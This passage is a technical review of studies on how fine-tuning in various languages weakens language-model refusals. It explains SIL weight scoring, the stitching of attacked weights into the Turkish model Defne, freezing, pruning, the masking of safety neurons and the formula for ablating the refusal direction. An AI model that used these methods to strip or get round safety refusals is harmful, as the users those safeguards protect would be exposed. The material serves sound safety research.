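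The researchers describe training in other languages as amplifying the effect of English training. In two-thirds of cases, training multiplied compliance by more for a copy trained and tested in another language than for the copy trained and tested in English. Most models start from a lower compliance rate outside English, so the same percentage-point rise multiplies compliance by more. In Gemma-3-1B, Hindi training multiplied compliance with Hindi prompts by 2.5, compared with 2.2 for English training and English prompts. But the Hindi rise was 25 percentage points, and the English rise was 35.

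### Checks on the cause

A model that becomes better at following instructions in general might also comply with more harmful ones. To test this, Hawkins et al. measured capability with a short version of the MMLU exam and sent the models ordinary requests. Gemma-3-1B's compliance with ordinary requests barely changed while its compliance with harmful ones more than doubled, so a general increase in helpfulness does not explain its result. In Llama-3.2-1B, harmful compliance rose as the exam score fell. Hawkins et al. conclude that changes in safety are largely independent of changes in capability, though the Gemma-3-1B copies with higher exam scores also tended to comply with more harmful requests.

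The damage also depends on the strength of the training. Under a lighter setting, Gemma-3-1B's compliance with English prompts reached 44.1% after English training, 36.8% after Portuguese and 44.8% after Hindi. Safety still weakened, but Portuguese examples did less damage than English ones, the reverse of the main setting. The paper describes drift in every model under the lighter setting, but Llama-3.2-1B's compliance rose only from 34.5% to 35.0% after English training. A ranking of languages by the damage they do may therefore not hold under other training conditions.

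Compliance in English usually stayed about the same when the researchers tripled the length of training. When they trained for even longer, it often fell to zero, which they attribute to a collapse of the models' abilities.

Because the main models were small, the researchers repeated part of the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and on Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion weights, using English and Hindi examples and the lighter setting. As with the smaller models, Llama complied with more English prompts after training and Qwen with fewer. However, English examples did more damage than Hindi ones to Llama-3.1-8B, the reverse of the result for Llama-3.2-1B.

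### Resource level and the Irish translations

Hawkins and colleagues tested whether low-resource languages lose the most safety. They compared each language's class on Joshi and colleagues' resource scale with the ratio of compliance after training to compliance before it, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

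| Model | Prompts in the training language | English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.70* | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.84* | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.23 | −0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.31 | 0.56 |

An asterisk marks a correlation with a p-value below 0.05. Both marked correlations are positive, so in these two models compliance grew more in higher-resource languages, the opposite of what readers might expect. This may be because the models write those languages well enough to comply.

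The evidence for even this pattern is weak. Only two of twelve correlations are significant at the usual threshold, each is based on nine languages, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for running twelve tests. None of the correlations for English prompts is significant, so a language's resource level did not reliably predict how much its harmless examples weakened safety in English.

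A language's resource level does not reliably predict how safe a model is in that language, even before fine-tuning. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models on the MultiJail prompts in ten languages, and 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

Irish complicates the correlations further because it was the only class 2 language in the experiment and also had the least accurate training data. Native speakers checked a tenth of each translated training set and rated 17% of the Irish examples inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language. Irish was also the only language in which training did not sharply raise Gemma-3-1B's compliance. This may be because Irish is a low-resource language or because many of the examples were wrong, and the experiment cannot distinguish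 between the two.

Translating answers back into English was another weak point. In a sample of 100 answers per language, between 91% and 99% kept their meaning in most languages, but only 74% did in Irish and Tagalog. The researchers argue that a judge can usually recognise compliance in an imperfect translation. Even so, the compliance rates for Irish and Tagalog deserve less weight than the rest.

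### How far the safety direction moved

Hawkins and colleagues also looked for an explanation inside the models. In each one they computed a safety direction **v**, the average activation on 44 harmful prompts minus the average on 44 ordinary ones, taken about four-fifths of the way through the network's layers. Fine-tuning shifts this vector by

$$\Delta\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{v}_{\text{after}} - \mathbf{v}_{\text{before}}$$

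They projected the shifts onto the two dimensions that captured most of the variation between copies and measured the distance *d* each copy had moved. They compared *d* with the change in compliance on English prompts.

The relationship depended on the model. In both Llama models, compliance rose most in the copies that had moved least, while those that had moved further refused about as often as the original. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, the copies that had moved least refused more than the original, and those that had moved further complied at a rate closer to the original's. Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-0.6B showed no consistent pattern.

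English training moved the safety direction furthest in five of the six models but often changed compliance the least. According to the researchers, English training changes a model a good deal but keeps the features its refusals depend on. Training in another language changes the model less but can make its response to harmful English prompts uncertain. The model then falls back on its family's default, which is to comply for Llama and to refuse for the larger Gemma and Qwen models.

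The account fits the pattern, but the researchers infer the uncertainty from the models' behaviour and do not measure it separately. They also do not explain why the defaults differ. The distance *d* ignores direction, so two copies whose vectors moved equally far in opposite directions get the same *d*. The English copy, which usually moved furthest and changed its behaviour little, may also strongly influence a correlation across so few languages.

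### Teaching a model a language it does not know

The models in that experiment already supported all nine languages. In their workshop paper *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) of the University of New Haven studied what happens when a model learns a language it does not know. They used one real low-resource language and two artificial ones. Before training, they checked that their base model, a Llama-3 chat model, did not recognise any of the three.

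The researchers translated Alpaca's set of about 52,000 everyday examples into the new languages and trained a separate copy of Llama-3 on each. Two more copies also learned from translation pairs between English and the new language. The researchers then sent each copy 100 harmful prompts, in English and in its new language, and GPT-4o labelled the answers unsafe, safe or neutral. The table gives the number of unsafe answers.

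| Training data | English prompts | New-language prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real language | 32 | 44 |
| Real language with translation pairs | 44 | 49 |
| First artificial language | 28 | 65 |
| First artificial language with translation pairs | 42 | 67 |
| Second artificial language | 32 | 59 |

Each copy gave more unsafe answers in its new language than in English, although the gap for the real language with translation pairs was only five prompts.

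The English column is the better measure of lost safety, because the original model could refuse in English but did not know the new languages. However, the paper gives no English score for the original model and includes no copy fine-tuned on Alpaca in English. Fine-tuning on English Alpaca alone weakened Llama-2's safety in Qi and colleagues' experiment, so some of the 28 to 44 unsafe answers in English probably came from fine-tuning on Alpaca rather than from the new language.

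A model that learns to write a language without seeing a refusal in it may answer harmful requests in that language while its English safety is intact, so the new-language column partly measures something other than lost safety. This seems to have happened with the hosted model that Upadhayay and Behzadan fine-tuned on 4,000 harmless examples, which gave 31 unsafe answers out of 100 in the new language but only 7 in English. The paper calls this model GPT-4o mini in one place and GPT-4o in another.

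Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned a new language from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, and still gave 57 unsafe answers in that language. The paper's text reports none in English, but the corresponding table shows 100, apparently because the figure is in the wrong column. The unsafe answers occurred because the model's safety training had not extended to the new language, not because fine-tuning had removed it.

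Translation pairs raised the number of unsafe English answers by 12 for the real language and 14 for the first artificial one. Upadhayay and Behzadan believe that training in a new language suppresses a model's English, and that translation pairs let it use its English knowledge again. The labels support this for the artificial language. Unsafe English answers rose from 28 to 42 and safe ones from 46 to 50, while neutral answers, which are neither clearly safe nor unsafe, fell from 26 to 8. Many of the neutral answers seem to have become usable. For the real language, however, safe answers fell from 61 to 55, so some refusals probably disappeared.

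The researchers also examined which language the model favoured at each layer while it wrote its answers. The late layers gave more probability to English words in safe answers than in unsafe ones, and the researchers conclude that English acts as an anchor for safety. But a model that learned its refusals in English may give English words more probability whenever it refuses, which would produce the same pattern. Copies trained with translation pairs also favoured English more overall and still gave more unsafe answers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that English protects safety.

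### Adapting larger models to real languages

Developers who adapt a model to a smaller language usually train it on far more than 1,000 examples. For *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. They tested each copy on MultiJail in its training language. Here are the shares of answers that Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, classified as unsafe.

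| Language | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 36.1% | 54.8% | 11.0% | 40.1% |
| Bengali | 36.6% | 36.9% | 17.0% | 20.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 17.8% | 27.2% | 27.9% |
| Telugu | 42.8% | 41.8% | 33.5% | 41.2% |

Only Korean, the language with the most resources of the four, shows a large rise in both models. This fits the positive correlations that Hawkins and colleagues found in their smallest Gemma and Llama models. Shin and Hwang trained the Korean copy of Llama more strongly than the others, which may explain some of its rise. But they trained the Korean, Bengali and Telugu copies of Qwen3 equally strongly, and the Korean copy still lost the most safety.

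The Swahili figures are doubtful. A second judge, Google's Gemma 3, rated 55.9% of the original Llama's Swahili answers unsafe, while Qwen3Guard rated only 14.7% unsafe. Human annotators checked 50 answers per language after translation into Korean. Qwen3Guard's labels matched theirs on every Korean answer but on only 70% of the Swahili answers, and Gemma's matched on 64% of the Swahili answers. The judges could easily miss a moderate change in Swahili safety.

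Shin and Hwang did not test the adapted copies in English, but *AfriGuard* allows a rough comparison between African languages and English. It used a judge model to score, out of 100, how well models handled the risks in safe and unsafe prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B scored 36.0 in African languages and 78.0 in English, while AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, an African-adapted model, scored 50.6 and 70.0. Adaptation may have improved safety in African languages and reduced it somewhat in English. Because these are two finished models, differences in their instruction training could also explain the gap.

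Some developers merge the adapted model's weights with the original's to preserve its earlier behaviour. *BYOL* (2026), which describes a way of adding languages to existing models, reports that merging helps keep the original's behaviour on bias and toxicity in English but is unlikely to guarantee safety in several languages.

### Harmful and harmless data compared

Harmful training sets pair harmful requests with compliant answers, which is the behaviour that the tests measure. Harmless sets contain no such examples, so any rise in harmful compliance after training on them is a side effect. Nearly every example in both kinds of set shows the model doing what the user asks, and harmless training may weaken refusals partly because it never rewards them.

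Poppi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful data caused a large rise in violations in every test language, in both of their models. Harmless data sometimes raised compliance, sometimes lowered it and sometimes had no clear effect. The contrast is sharpest among the Qwen models, where harmful English examples removed many of Qwen-2-7B's refusals but harmless examples reduced the compliance of Qwen3-8B and Qwen-14B. The harmful content best explains the uniform rise, because harmless data should have had a more consistent effect if fine-tuning or a change of language were enough by itself to remove refusals.

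Training on harmless data can still seriously weaken an individual model's safety. Gemma-3-1B's compliance rate rose by 35 to 47 points, about as much as violation rates rose after training on harmful data. The two rates are not equivalent, and the models, prompts and training strengths also differ, so only the direction and consistency of the changes can be compared.

The experiments with harmless data rule out different explanations. Hawkins and colleagues excluded harmful content and used a harmless English control, so they could separate the effect of the language from that of fine-tuning, though translation errors could still have affected the results. Upadhayay and Behzadan chose languages that the base model did not know, which rules out earlier skill in the language as the cause, but without an English control they cannot say how much of the damage came from the new language. Shin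 and Hwang show that harmless adaptation can weaken safety in a model with eight billion weights, though only in the training language.

None of these studies tested harmless data across every combination of training and test languages, so it is unknown whether the damage from harmless Portuguese examples also reaches Hindi or Greek. After Hindi training, Llama-3.2-1B complied more in English but less in Hindi. This does not fit easily with the idea that a model's refusals depend entirely on weights shared by all its languages. If they did, refusals in the two languages should have weakened together, unless the training also made the model worse at answering in Hindi.

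## Evidence from weights: which parameters the attack changes

The behavioural experiments do not show whether a model's refusals depend on weights that all its languages share. To find out, Poppi and colleagues looked for the weights through which a fine-tuning attack works and checked whether they were the same in every language.

### Scoring each weight

Their method adapts an earlier one for English. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) ranked the weights of Meta's Llama-2 chat models by a score called SNIP. SNIP estimates how much the model's loss on an answer would change if a weight were set to zero. The loss is low when the model assigns that answer a high probability. They scored the weights on refusals of harmful requests, then excluded those that also mattered for ordinary tasks, which left about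 3% of the weights. Setting these to zero raised the share of harmful prompts that the model answered without a refusal from 0 to over 90%, while its accuracy on ordinary tasks fell only slightly.

Poppi and colleagues wanted the weights that matter in an attack, so they replaced "becomes zero" with "takes the value it has after the attack". They call their method Safety Information Localization (SIL). It needs the original model, an attacked copy and a small calibration set *D* of harmful requests with harmful answers, kept separate from the training data. The score of weight *i* is

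$$\mathrm{SIL}_i = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left|\left(\theta_i^{\text{attacked}} - \theta_i^{\text{original}}\right)\cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

The bracket is the amount by which the attack changed the weight. The last factor is the gradient, which measures how steeply the loss on the harmful answer *x* rises or falls with that weight in the original model. Their product estimates how much this change altered the model's tendency to give the harmful answer. A mask assigns 1 to the 20% of weights with the highest scores and 0 to the rest.

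The researchers compared SIL with SNIP and with a ranking by the size of the change alone. Three invented weights show how the methods differ.

| Weight | Original value | Change in the attack | Gradient | SNIP score | SIL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.001 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.004 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.008 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 30 | 6.0 | 0 |

Ranking by size of change puts parameter B first, although its change hardly affects harmful answers. SNIP ranks parameter C first because harmful answers depend heavily on it, even though the attack did not change it. SIL ranks parameter A first because the attack changed it and that change affected harmful answers.

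Because the formula takes an absolute value, a change that made the harmful answer less likely scores the same as one that made it more likely by the same amount. A SIL mask therefore probably contains some weights whose changes worked against the attack. The score is also an approximation that gets worse as the changes grow, because the gradient only describes the effect of changes near the original value.

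### Copying the selected weights back

A high score does not prove that a weight matters, so Poppi and colleagues tested the masks by stitching. They copied the selected weights from the attacked model into the original and left the rest alone:

$$\theta^{\text{stitched}} = (1-\gamma)\odot\theta^{\text{original}} + \gamma\odot\theta^{\text{attacked}}$$

Here γ is the mask and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. If the stitched model stops refusing, the copied weights are enough to remove at least some of its refusals.

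Any ranking works if enough weights are copied, because copying all of them reproduces the attacked model. The useful measure is how few weights each method needs. With SIL, copying 20% of the weights gave violation rates on English prompts similar to those of the full attack, in both Qwen-2 and Llama-3.1. SNIP and the size-of-change ranking needed more weights. The comparison did not include copying a random 20%, which would have shown how much damage an arbitrary selection does.

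Poppi and colleagues call the safety information sparse, but they selected a fifth of Qwen-2's seven billion weights, or about 1.4 billion. That share is several times the one Wei and colleagues isolated. Changing these weights removed refusals but also reduced the model's Bengali ability. The stitched model scored 42.0 on Bengali MMLU, as low as the model after the full attack.

### Measuring how much two languages share

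SIL can produce a separate mask for each language from a single attacked model. For example, to find the Italian mask of a copy attacked in English, the researchers kept the weight changes from the English attack but calculated the gradients on harmful Italian text. This mask marks the weight changes from the English attack that matter most for harmful answers in Italian.

The Shared Information Ratio (SIR) measures the overlap between two such masks:

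$$\mathrm{SIR}_{a,b} = \frac{|\gamma_a \cap \gamma_b|}{k}$$

The numerator is the number of weights in both masks, and *k* is the number in each. Suppose a model has 100 weights, so each mask holds 20. If the English and Italian masks share 18 weights, the SIR is 18/20, or 90%. Two random masks would share about four weights, for an SIR of about 20%.

The next table gives the measured ratios in percent. Each row compares the attack language's mask with the masks for four other languages, and then with a mask based on harmless instructions. The last column is the share of the attack language's mask that is in all five languages' masks.

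| Model | Attack language | Overlap with other languages | Overlap with harmless data | All five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 | English | Italian 90.5, Chinese 71.4, Bengali 67.7, Arabic 61.5 | 36.2 | 45.8 |
| Qwen-2 | Italian | English 83.4, Chinese 83.3, Bengali 58.0, Arabic 54.3 | 36.1 | 44.2 |
| Qwen-2 | Chinese | Italian 84.6, English 69.7, Bengali 50.4, Arabic 50.4 | 36.9 | 40.7 |
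| Llama-3.1 | English | French, Hindi, Russian and Tagalog 98.9 each | 49.5 | 97.9 |
| Llama-3.1 | French | Tagalog 69.3, Russian 68.9, English 67.4, Hindi 67.2 | 52.7 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1 | Hindi | Tagalog 71.2, English 69.9, French 68.0, Russian 66.7 | 50.8 | 57.0 |

Every overlap between two languages exceeds the overlap with harmless data in the same row. Poppi and colleagues conclude that the models contain language-agnostic safety parameters, and that an attack in one language damages safety across languages by changing them. They explain the very high figures for English-trained Llama-3.1 by citing earlier findings that Llama models represent concepts in a form closer to English than to other languages.

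### What the overlap can establish

All the masks in a row use the same weight changes, because they come from the same attacked model. A weight that the attack changed a lot tends to score highly whichever text is used to compute the gradient. The method therefore produces some overlap on its own, so the 20% overlap expected between random masks is too low a baseline.

The harmless mask should correct for this if it uses the same weight changes. The paper first describes it as a mask from the attacked model with harmless calibration text, and later as a comparison of harmful with harmless fine-tuning. The weight changes are held fixed only under the first description.

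Even then, the researchers don't report how much the masks overlap between translations of the same harmless text, although they had translated the harmless dataset into their attack languages. The harmful texts in the five languages are translations of the same examples, while the harmless text comes from a different dataset on different subjects. Two translations of one harmless text might also select largely the same weights. If the masks for harmless instructions in English and Italian overlapped by 90%, the high SIR between harmful texts would reflect how a multilingual model processes translations in general, and would be weak evidence about safety.

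English-only work suggests that the wording of the calibration set strongly affects which weights are identified as important for safety. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) used four published methods to look for "safety regions" in several models, running each on ten different sets of harmful examples. They measured overlap as intersection over union, the number of weights in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one. With SNIP, the overlap was only 0.28 to 0.46, and it fell to 0.15 to 0.26 after they removed weights important for ordinary tasks. With Wanda, a related score, it was 0.55 to 0.72 before that removal, so the overlap also depends on the method.

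These figures are not comparable with an SIR between two masks, since ten regions have more chances to differ. But Li and colleagues also found that for SNIP and Wanda, sets of harmful examples with more similar meanings produced regions with more overlap, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.77. Translations have nearly identical meanings, so using them to make the languages comparable may also raise the SIR. Comparing masks from two different sets of English examples would show how much of the SIR comes from the shared content.

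The all-language column needs its own baseline. Five random 20% masks would share only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of each mask's weights, so the 45.8% for English-trained Qwen-2 is far above chance. It is also higher than the pairwise figures would predict. If weights in the English mask fell into the Italian, Chinese, Bengali and Arabic masks independently, about 27% (0.905 × 0.714 × 0.677 × 0.615) would be in all of them. The same weights evidently recur across languages, but shared weight changes would produce this too.

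Poppi and colleagues compare the five-way overlap with the overlap between one harmful and one harmless mask. This comparison is strict in one respect, because five masks can never share more than the least similar two do. Even so, the margin is small for Qwen-2 trained in Chinese (40.7% against 36.9%) and only six or seven points for Llama-3.1 trained in French or Hindi. The researchers calculated each mask from 16 examples and one attack, and they give no error range. A fairer comparison would be the five-way overlap of masks for the same harmless text in five languages.

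The results for Llama-3.1 also show that SIR depends on the attack. The English and French masks overlap by 98.9% in the copy trained in English but by 67.4% in the copy trained in French. Both cases use the same gradients, which come from the original model and the same calibration texts, so the difference must come from the weight changes. Qwen-2's figures vary less, at 71.4% for English and 69.7% for Chinese. A high SIR is therefore evidence that a particular attack changed weights that matter for harmful answers in several languages, but weaker evidence that the model stored safety in a language-independent place before the attack.

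The overlap also does not predict how much damage an attack does, and weights shared by two languages can have different effects in each. After Chinese training, Qwen-2 had a higher violation rate in English than in Chinese, although the Chinese mask overlaps only 69.7% with the English one.

### How much damage the shared weights cause

Stitching gives more direct evidence than overlap. Poppi and colleagues copied into the original Qwen-2 only the weights that were in all five masks after English training. These shared weights make up 45.8% of a mask that covers 20% of the model's weights, or about 9% of all its weights.

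| Test language | Original model | Full attack | Shared weights only | Part of the rise restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0% | 50.8% | 31.7% | 62% |
| Italian | 6.1% | 50.2% | 22.5% | 37% |
| Chinese | 0.0% | 48.6% | 20.0% | 41% |
| Bengali | 9.0% | 40.0% | 29.8% | 67% |
| Arabic | 3.4% | 42.5% | 23.8% | 52% |

The violation rate rose by at least 16 points in every language, which supports the claim that one set of changed weights can weaken refusals in all five. But this set reproduced only 37% to 67% of the damage. The rest depends on weights outside the set, some of which may matter more in one language than another. Weights can also act together, so the remaining damage need not come from weights specific to one language.

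Copying only the changes to weights common to the masks of two languages had a larger effect. On English prompts, the resulting models had violation rates similar to the full attack's, while a comparison model based on harmless data stayed safe. This makes it unlikely that copying just any large set of changes would have had the same effect, though the paper doesn't report a test with randomly chosen changes.

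### Freezing and alternative pathways

If a model's refusals depended entirely on a known set of weights, freezing those weights, so that training can't change them, should preserve the refusals. Wei and colleagues tested this in English on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They froze the weights with the highest safety scores, then fine-tuned the model on harmless Alpaca examples.

Freezing weights hardly helped when Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 50 examples. The model answered 91% of harmful prompts without refusing when no weights were frozen, 91% when 48% were frozen, and 85% when 67% were frozen. With only ten examples, freezing 67% of the weights lowered the share from 53% to 23%, so freezing offered some protection against very light training. Wei and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning may create alternative pathways to a harmful answer that avoid the original safety mechanism.

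Poppi and colleagues tested this idea in several languages. They attacked a model, found the weights shared by all five masks, and froze those weights in the original model. Then they repeated the attack and ran SIL again. None of the newly found weights were among the frozen ones, and stitching the new weights into the original model raised its violation rates. They present both results as evidence for alternative pathways.

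Only the second is evidence. A frozen weight does not change, so its SIL score is zero whatever its gradient, and it will not enter the new mask as long as enough other weights have changed. The method would therefore have produced the reported overlap of 0.0% whether or not the attack found another route.

After English training with the shared weights frozen, stitching the new weights into Qwen-2 raised its violation rate to 30.5% in English, 23.2% in Italian and 30.8% in Bengali, all within about a point of the rates before freezing. The rates in Chinese (16.2% against 20.0%) and Arabic (17.5% against 23.8%) were lower than before freezing. An attack can therefore weaken refusals in five languages without changing the weights that SIL first identified.

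The new set was larger, however. After freezing, the five masks shared 99.9% of their weights, so the researchers copied almost the whole 20%, compared with about 9% earlier. It took roughly twice as many weights to do similar damage, which fits the idea that the frozen weights were more effective.

The rise from 45.8% to 99.9% must come from how the second attack distributed its weight changes, because the gradients were the same in both attacks and only the weight changes differed. Poppi and colleagues take the 99.9% to mean that few weights with safety information remained after freezing, so the languages had to share them. But the rise need not be evidence of how the original model stored its safety information.

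The experiment also does not show whether the attack created a new way to weaken refusals or used one that already existed. Refusals may depend on many weights, with SIL finding only those that are most efficient to change, so an attacker who cannot change these could change others. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that safety may be spread through the network in a way that varies with the input, or that other neurons may take over when part of the network is frozen. In any of these cases, changing one set of weights can be enough to weaken refusals, even if changing others would also work.

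### A model adapted to Turkish

Adapting an open model to a new language changes its weights, so weights found by attacking the parent might not work in the adapted version. Poppi and colleagues tested this on Defne, a community version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on Turkish instructions. They copied the shared weights of an attacked Llama-3.1 into Defne and measured its violation rate on MultiJail.

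| Test language | Before stitching | After stitching |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 25.7% |
| Arabic | 0.3% | 22.6% |
| Chinese | 0.9% | 20.7% |
| Turkish | 2.9% | 19.4% |
| Bengali | 7.4% | 18.4% |
| Italian | 1.3% | 11.7% |

The researchers had not used Turkish to find the weights, yet the Turkish violation rate rose by 16.5 points, more than the Italian or Bengali rate did. Models adapted from an open model can therefore keep a weakness found in the original. Adaptation had not changed the relevant weights enough to prevent this.

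The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether safety is independent of language. Llama-3.1 had already learned some Turkish in pretraining, and the researchers tested only one adapted model. They do not report whether Defne kept its Turkish ability after stitching. Copying weights from the attacked parent also overwrites part of the Turkish adaptation, so stitching may have partly returned the model to an earlier state.

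### Pruning the ability to produce harmful answers

SIL takes its gradients from harmful answers, so it may select the weights that help a model write such answers rather than those that make it refuse. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the two abilities depend largely on different weights.

They scored weights with a signed version of SNIP, using harmful answers to English requests. Unlike SIL, this score keeps the direction of a weight's effect, so they could select only weights that make a harmful answer more likely. From these, they excluded weights important for ordinary tasks and pruned the rest by setting them to zero. They pruned only 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

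Pruning sharply reduced harmful answers in English, even when the researchers forced an answer to begin as if the model were complying. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their dangers. When the researchers also removed a pruned model's refusals, it often produced incoherent text where the unpruned model gave a harmful answer. Removing refusals and removing harmful output thus changed largely separate weights.

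Orgad and colleagues then tested the pruned models in English and nine other languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They machine-translated harmful prompts and scored the answers on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. In a second version of the test, they combined each prompt with a known English role-playing jailbreak, a text written to get around a model's refusals. The table shows the average scores over the ten languages.

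| Model | Translation only, before | Translation only, after pruning | With the jailbreak, before | With the jailbreak, after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.085 | 0.005 | 0.238 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.064 | 0.011 | 0.150 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.066 | 0.017 | 0.337 | 0.002 |

Plain translation rarely produced harmful answers even before pruning, so the jailbreak is the more informative test. Under the jailbreak, pruning cut Qwen2.5-32B's average score in the three low-resource languages from 0.309 to 0.001, although the researchers had chosen the weights using English text alone. This is good evidence that a model uses some of the same weights to produce harmful output in several languages.

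The pruning results are limited as evidence about language. The jailbreak text was English, so the models may have treated the task partly as an English one. Pruned models also refuse more often, and the researchers separated this effect from a real loss of ability only in English. The tests of general ability use English benchmarks, so it is unclear whether pruning damaged the models' Swahili or Bengali.

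The study offers a possible reason, other than shared refusals, why attacks in one language might spread to others. If the same parameters produce harmful answers in every language, fine-tuning on harmful examples in Bengali could strengthen harmful output in English too. Fine-tuning the pruned models on harmful examples largely restored their harmful output, though the answers sometimes looked like instructions but lacked usable content. Orgad and colleagues did not vary the language of that training, so the link to cross-lingual attacks remains a hypothesis.

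### Neurons and pathways that languages share

Other researchers have looked for the parts of an intact model that become active when it refuses. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) and its successor *Who Bridges Safety?* both use English as the point of comparison. The first defines a language's shared safety neurons as those that are also safety neurons for English. According to *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), earlier work found that the safety neurons shared by high- and low-resource languages make up less than 0.3% of all neurons.

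Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, extended the search from single neurons to connections between them. A neuron here is one of the intermediate values that a layer calculates. For ten languages, including English, Swahili, Nepali and Afrikaans, they first selected neurons that contributed strongly to refusals but not to ordinary answers. They then linked two of these neurons in neighbouring layers if the two were active together more consistently on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones, or if altering the first changed the second more than altering random neurons did.

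The links for a language are called its safety pathways, and the ones it has in common with English are called its shared pathways. To test these pathways, Miao and colleagues masked their neurons by replacing each neuron's activation with its average on harmless prompts. The next table shows the average share of harmful prompts in languages other than English that got an unsafe answer, as judged by GPT-4o.

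| Model and test set | No masking | Random pathways | Shared pathways | All safety pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 31.4% | 31.2% | 52.7% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 43.9% | 41.1% | 53.7% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 32.5% | 32.3% | 91.7% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 43.9% | 44.1% | 79.0% | 77.4% |

Masking the same number of random pathways as shared ones did almost nothing. This control, which the SIL stitching experiments lack, is strong evidence that refusals in other languages depend partly on neurons also used for English refusals. The dependence appears much greater in Qwen3 than in Llama-3.1.

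In the Qwen3 results, masking only the shared pathways did more damage than masking all of them, which is puzzling because the shared pathways are a subset. Masking the larger set may also have harmed the model's ability to write a usable answer, which would lower the rate. Miao and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the shared pathways are especially important.

Each shared set is defined by comparison with English, so Swahili and Korean might each have different parts in common with English. *Safety Kernel* (2026) avoids this problem by identifying safety neurons separately in every language and keeping only those that appear in all of them. Suppressing these common neurons weakened refusals in several languages. Setting them to the state they have during a safe refusal reduced unsafe answers in other languages.

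These experiments concern an intact model's refusals, whereas SIL identifies weights that an attack has changed. A fine-tuning attack might work by altering the shared neurons, or by leaving them unchanged and altering how later layers use their output. The freezing results show that an attack does not have to depend on one particular set of weights.

How much is shared across languages also varies between models and layers. *When Safety Speaks a Language* reports that languages share safety features most in a network's middle layers, while safety signals are strongest in other layers. In some models, safety features are closely tied to the features that identify a language, and these models' refusals are less uniform across languages. Changing safety-related weights in such a model can also disturb its handling of the language itself. This may explain the lower Bengali score of Qwen-2's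 stitched copy, though the copied weights could equally have carried unrelated damage from the fine-tuning.

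## Evidence from activations: is there one refusal direction for all languages

The overlaps between languages that Poppi and colleagues measured depend partly on which weights each attack changed. Other experiments avoid this problem by leaving the weights unchanged. Researchers compute a refusal direction from prompts in one language, remove it from the model's activations (the numbers the model calculates as it reads a prompt) and check whether the model still refuses harmful prompts in other languages.

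### Finding, removing and adding a direction

For each token of a prompt (a word or a piece of one), a language model keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer reads this list and adds to it. Let $\mathbf{x}_{i,l}(t)$ be the list at token position *i* and layer *l* for prompt *t*. The refusal direction is its average over a set of harmful prompts minus its average over a set of harmless ones:

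$$\mathbf{r}_{i,l} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}}\mathbf{x}_{i,l}(t)\; - \;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}}\mathbf{x}_{i,l}(t)$$

Whatever the two sets have in common, such as their language, largely cancels out. Researchers calculate this vector for every layer at the last few token positions to get many candidates. They remove each candidate in turn and keep the one whose removal most reduces the chance that the model starts its answer with a typical refusal word, such as "Sorry". They reject candidates whose removal changes the model's predictions too much in general.

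To remove a direction, they subtract the part of each activation that lies along it:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the direction scaled to length 1. As an invented example with two numbers instead of thousands, take the activation (5, 0) and the direction (0.6, 0.8). The activation extends 5 × 0.6 = 3 units along the direction, so the subtraction takes away 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4). This leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along the direction. Researchers do this in every layer and at every token position, because a later layer could otherwise write the direction back. Adding a direction takes only one layer:

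$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{r}$$

The number α sets the strength of the push.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) established the method in English. The chat models in that study refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but far fewer after the researchers removed the refusal direction. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions.

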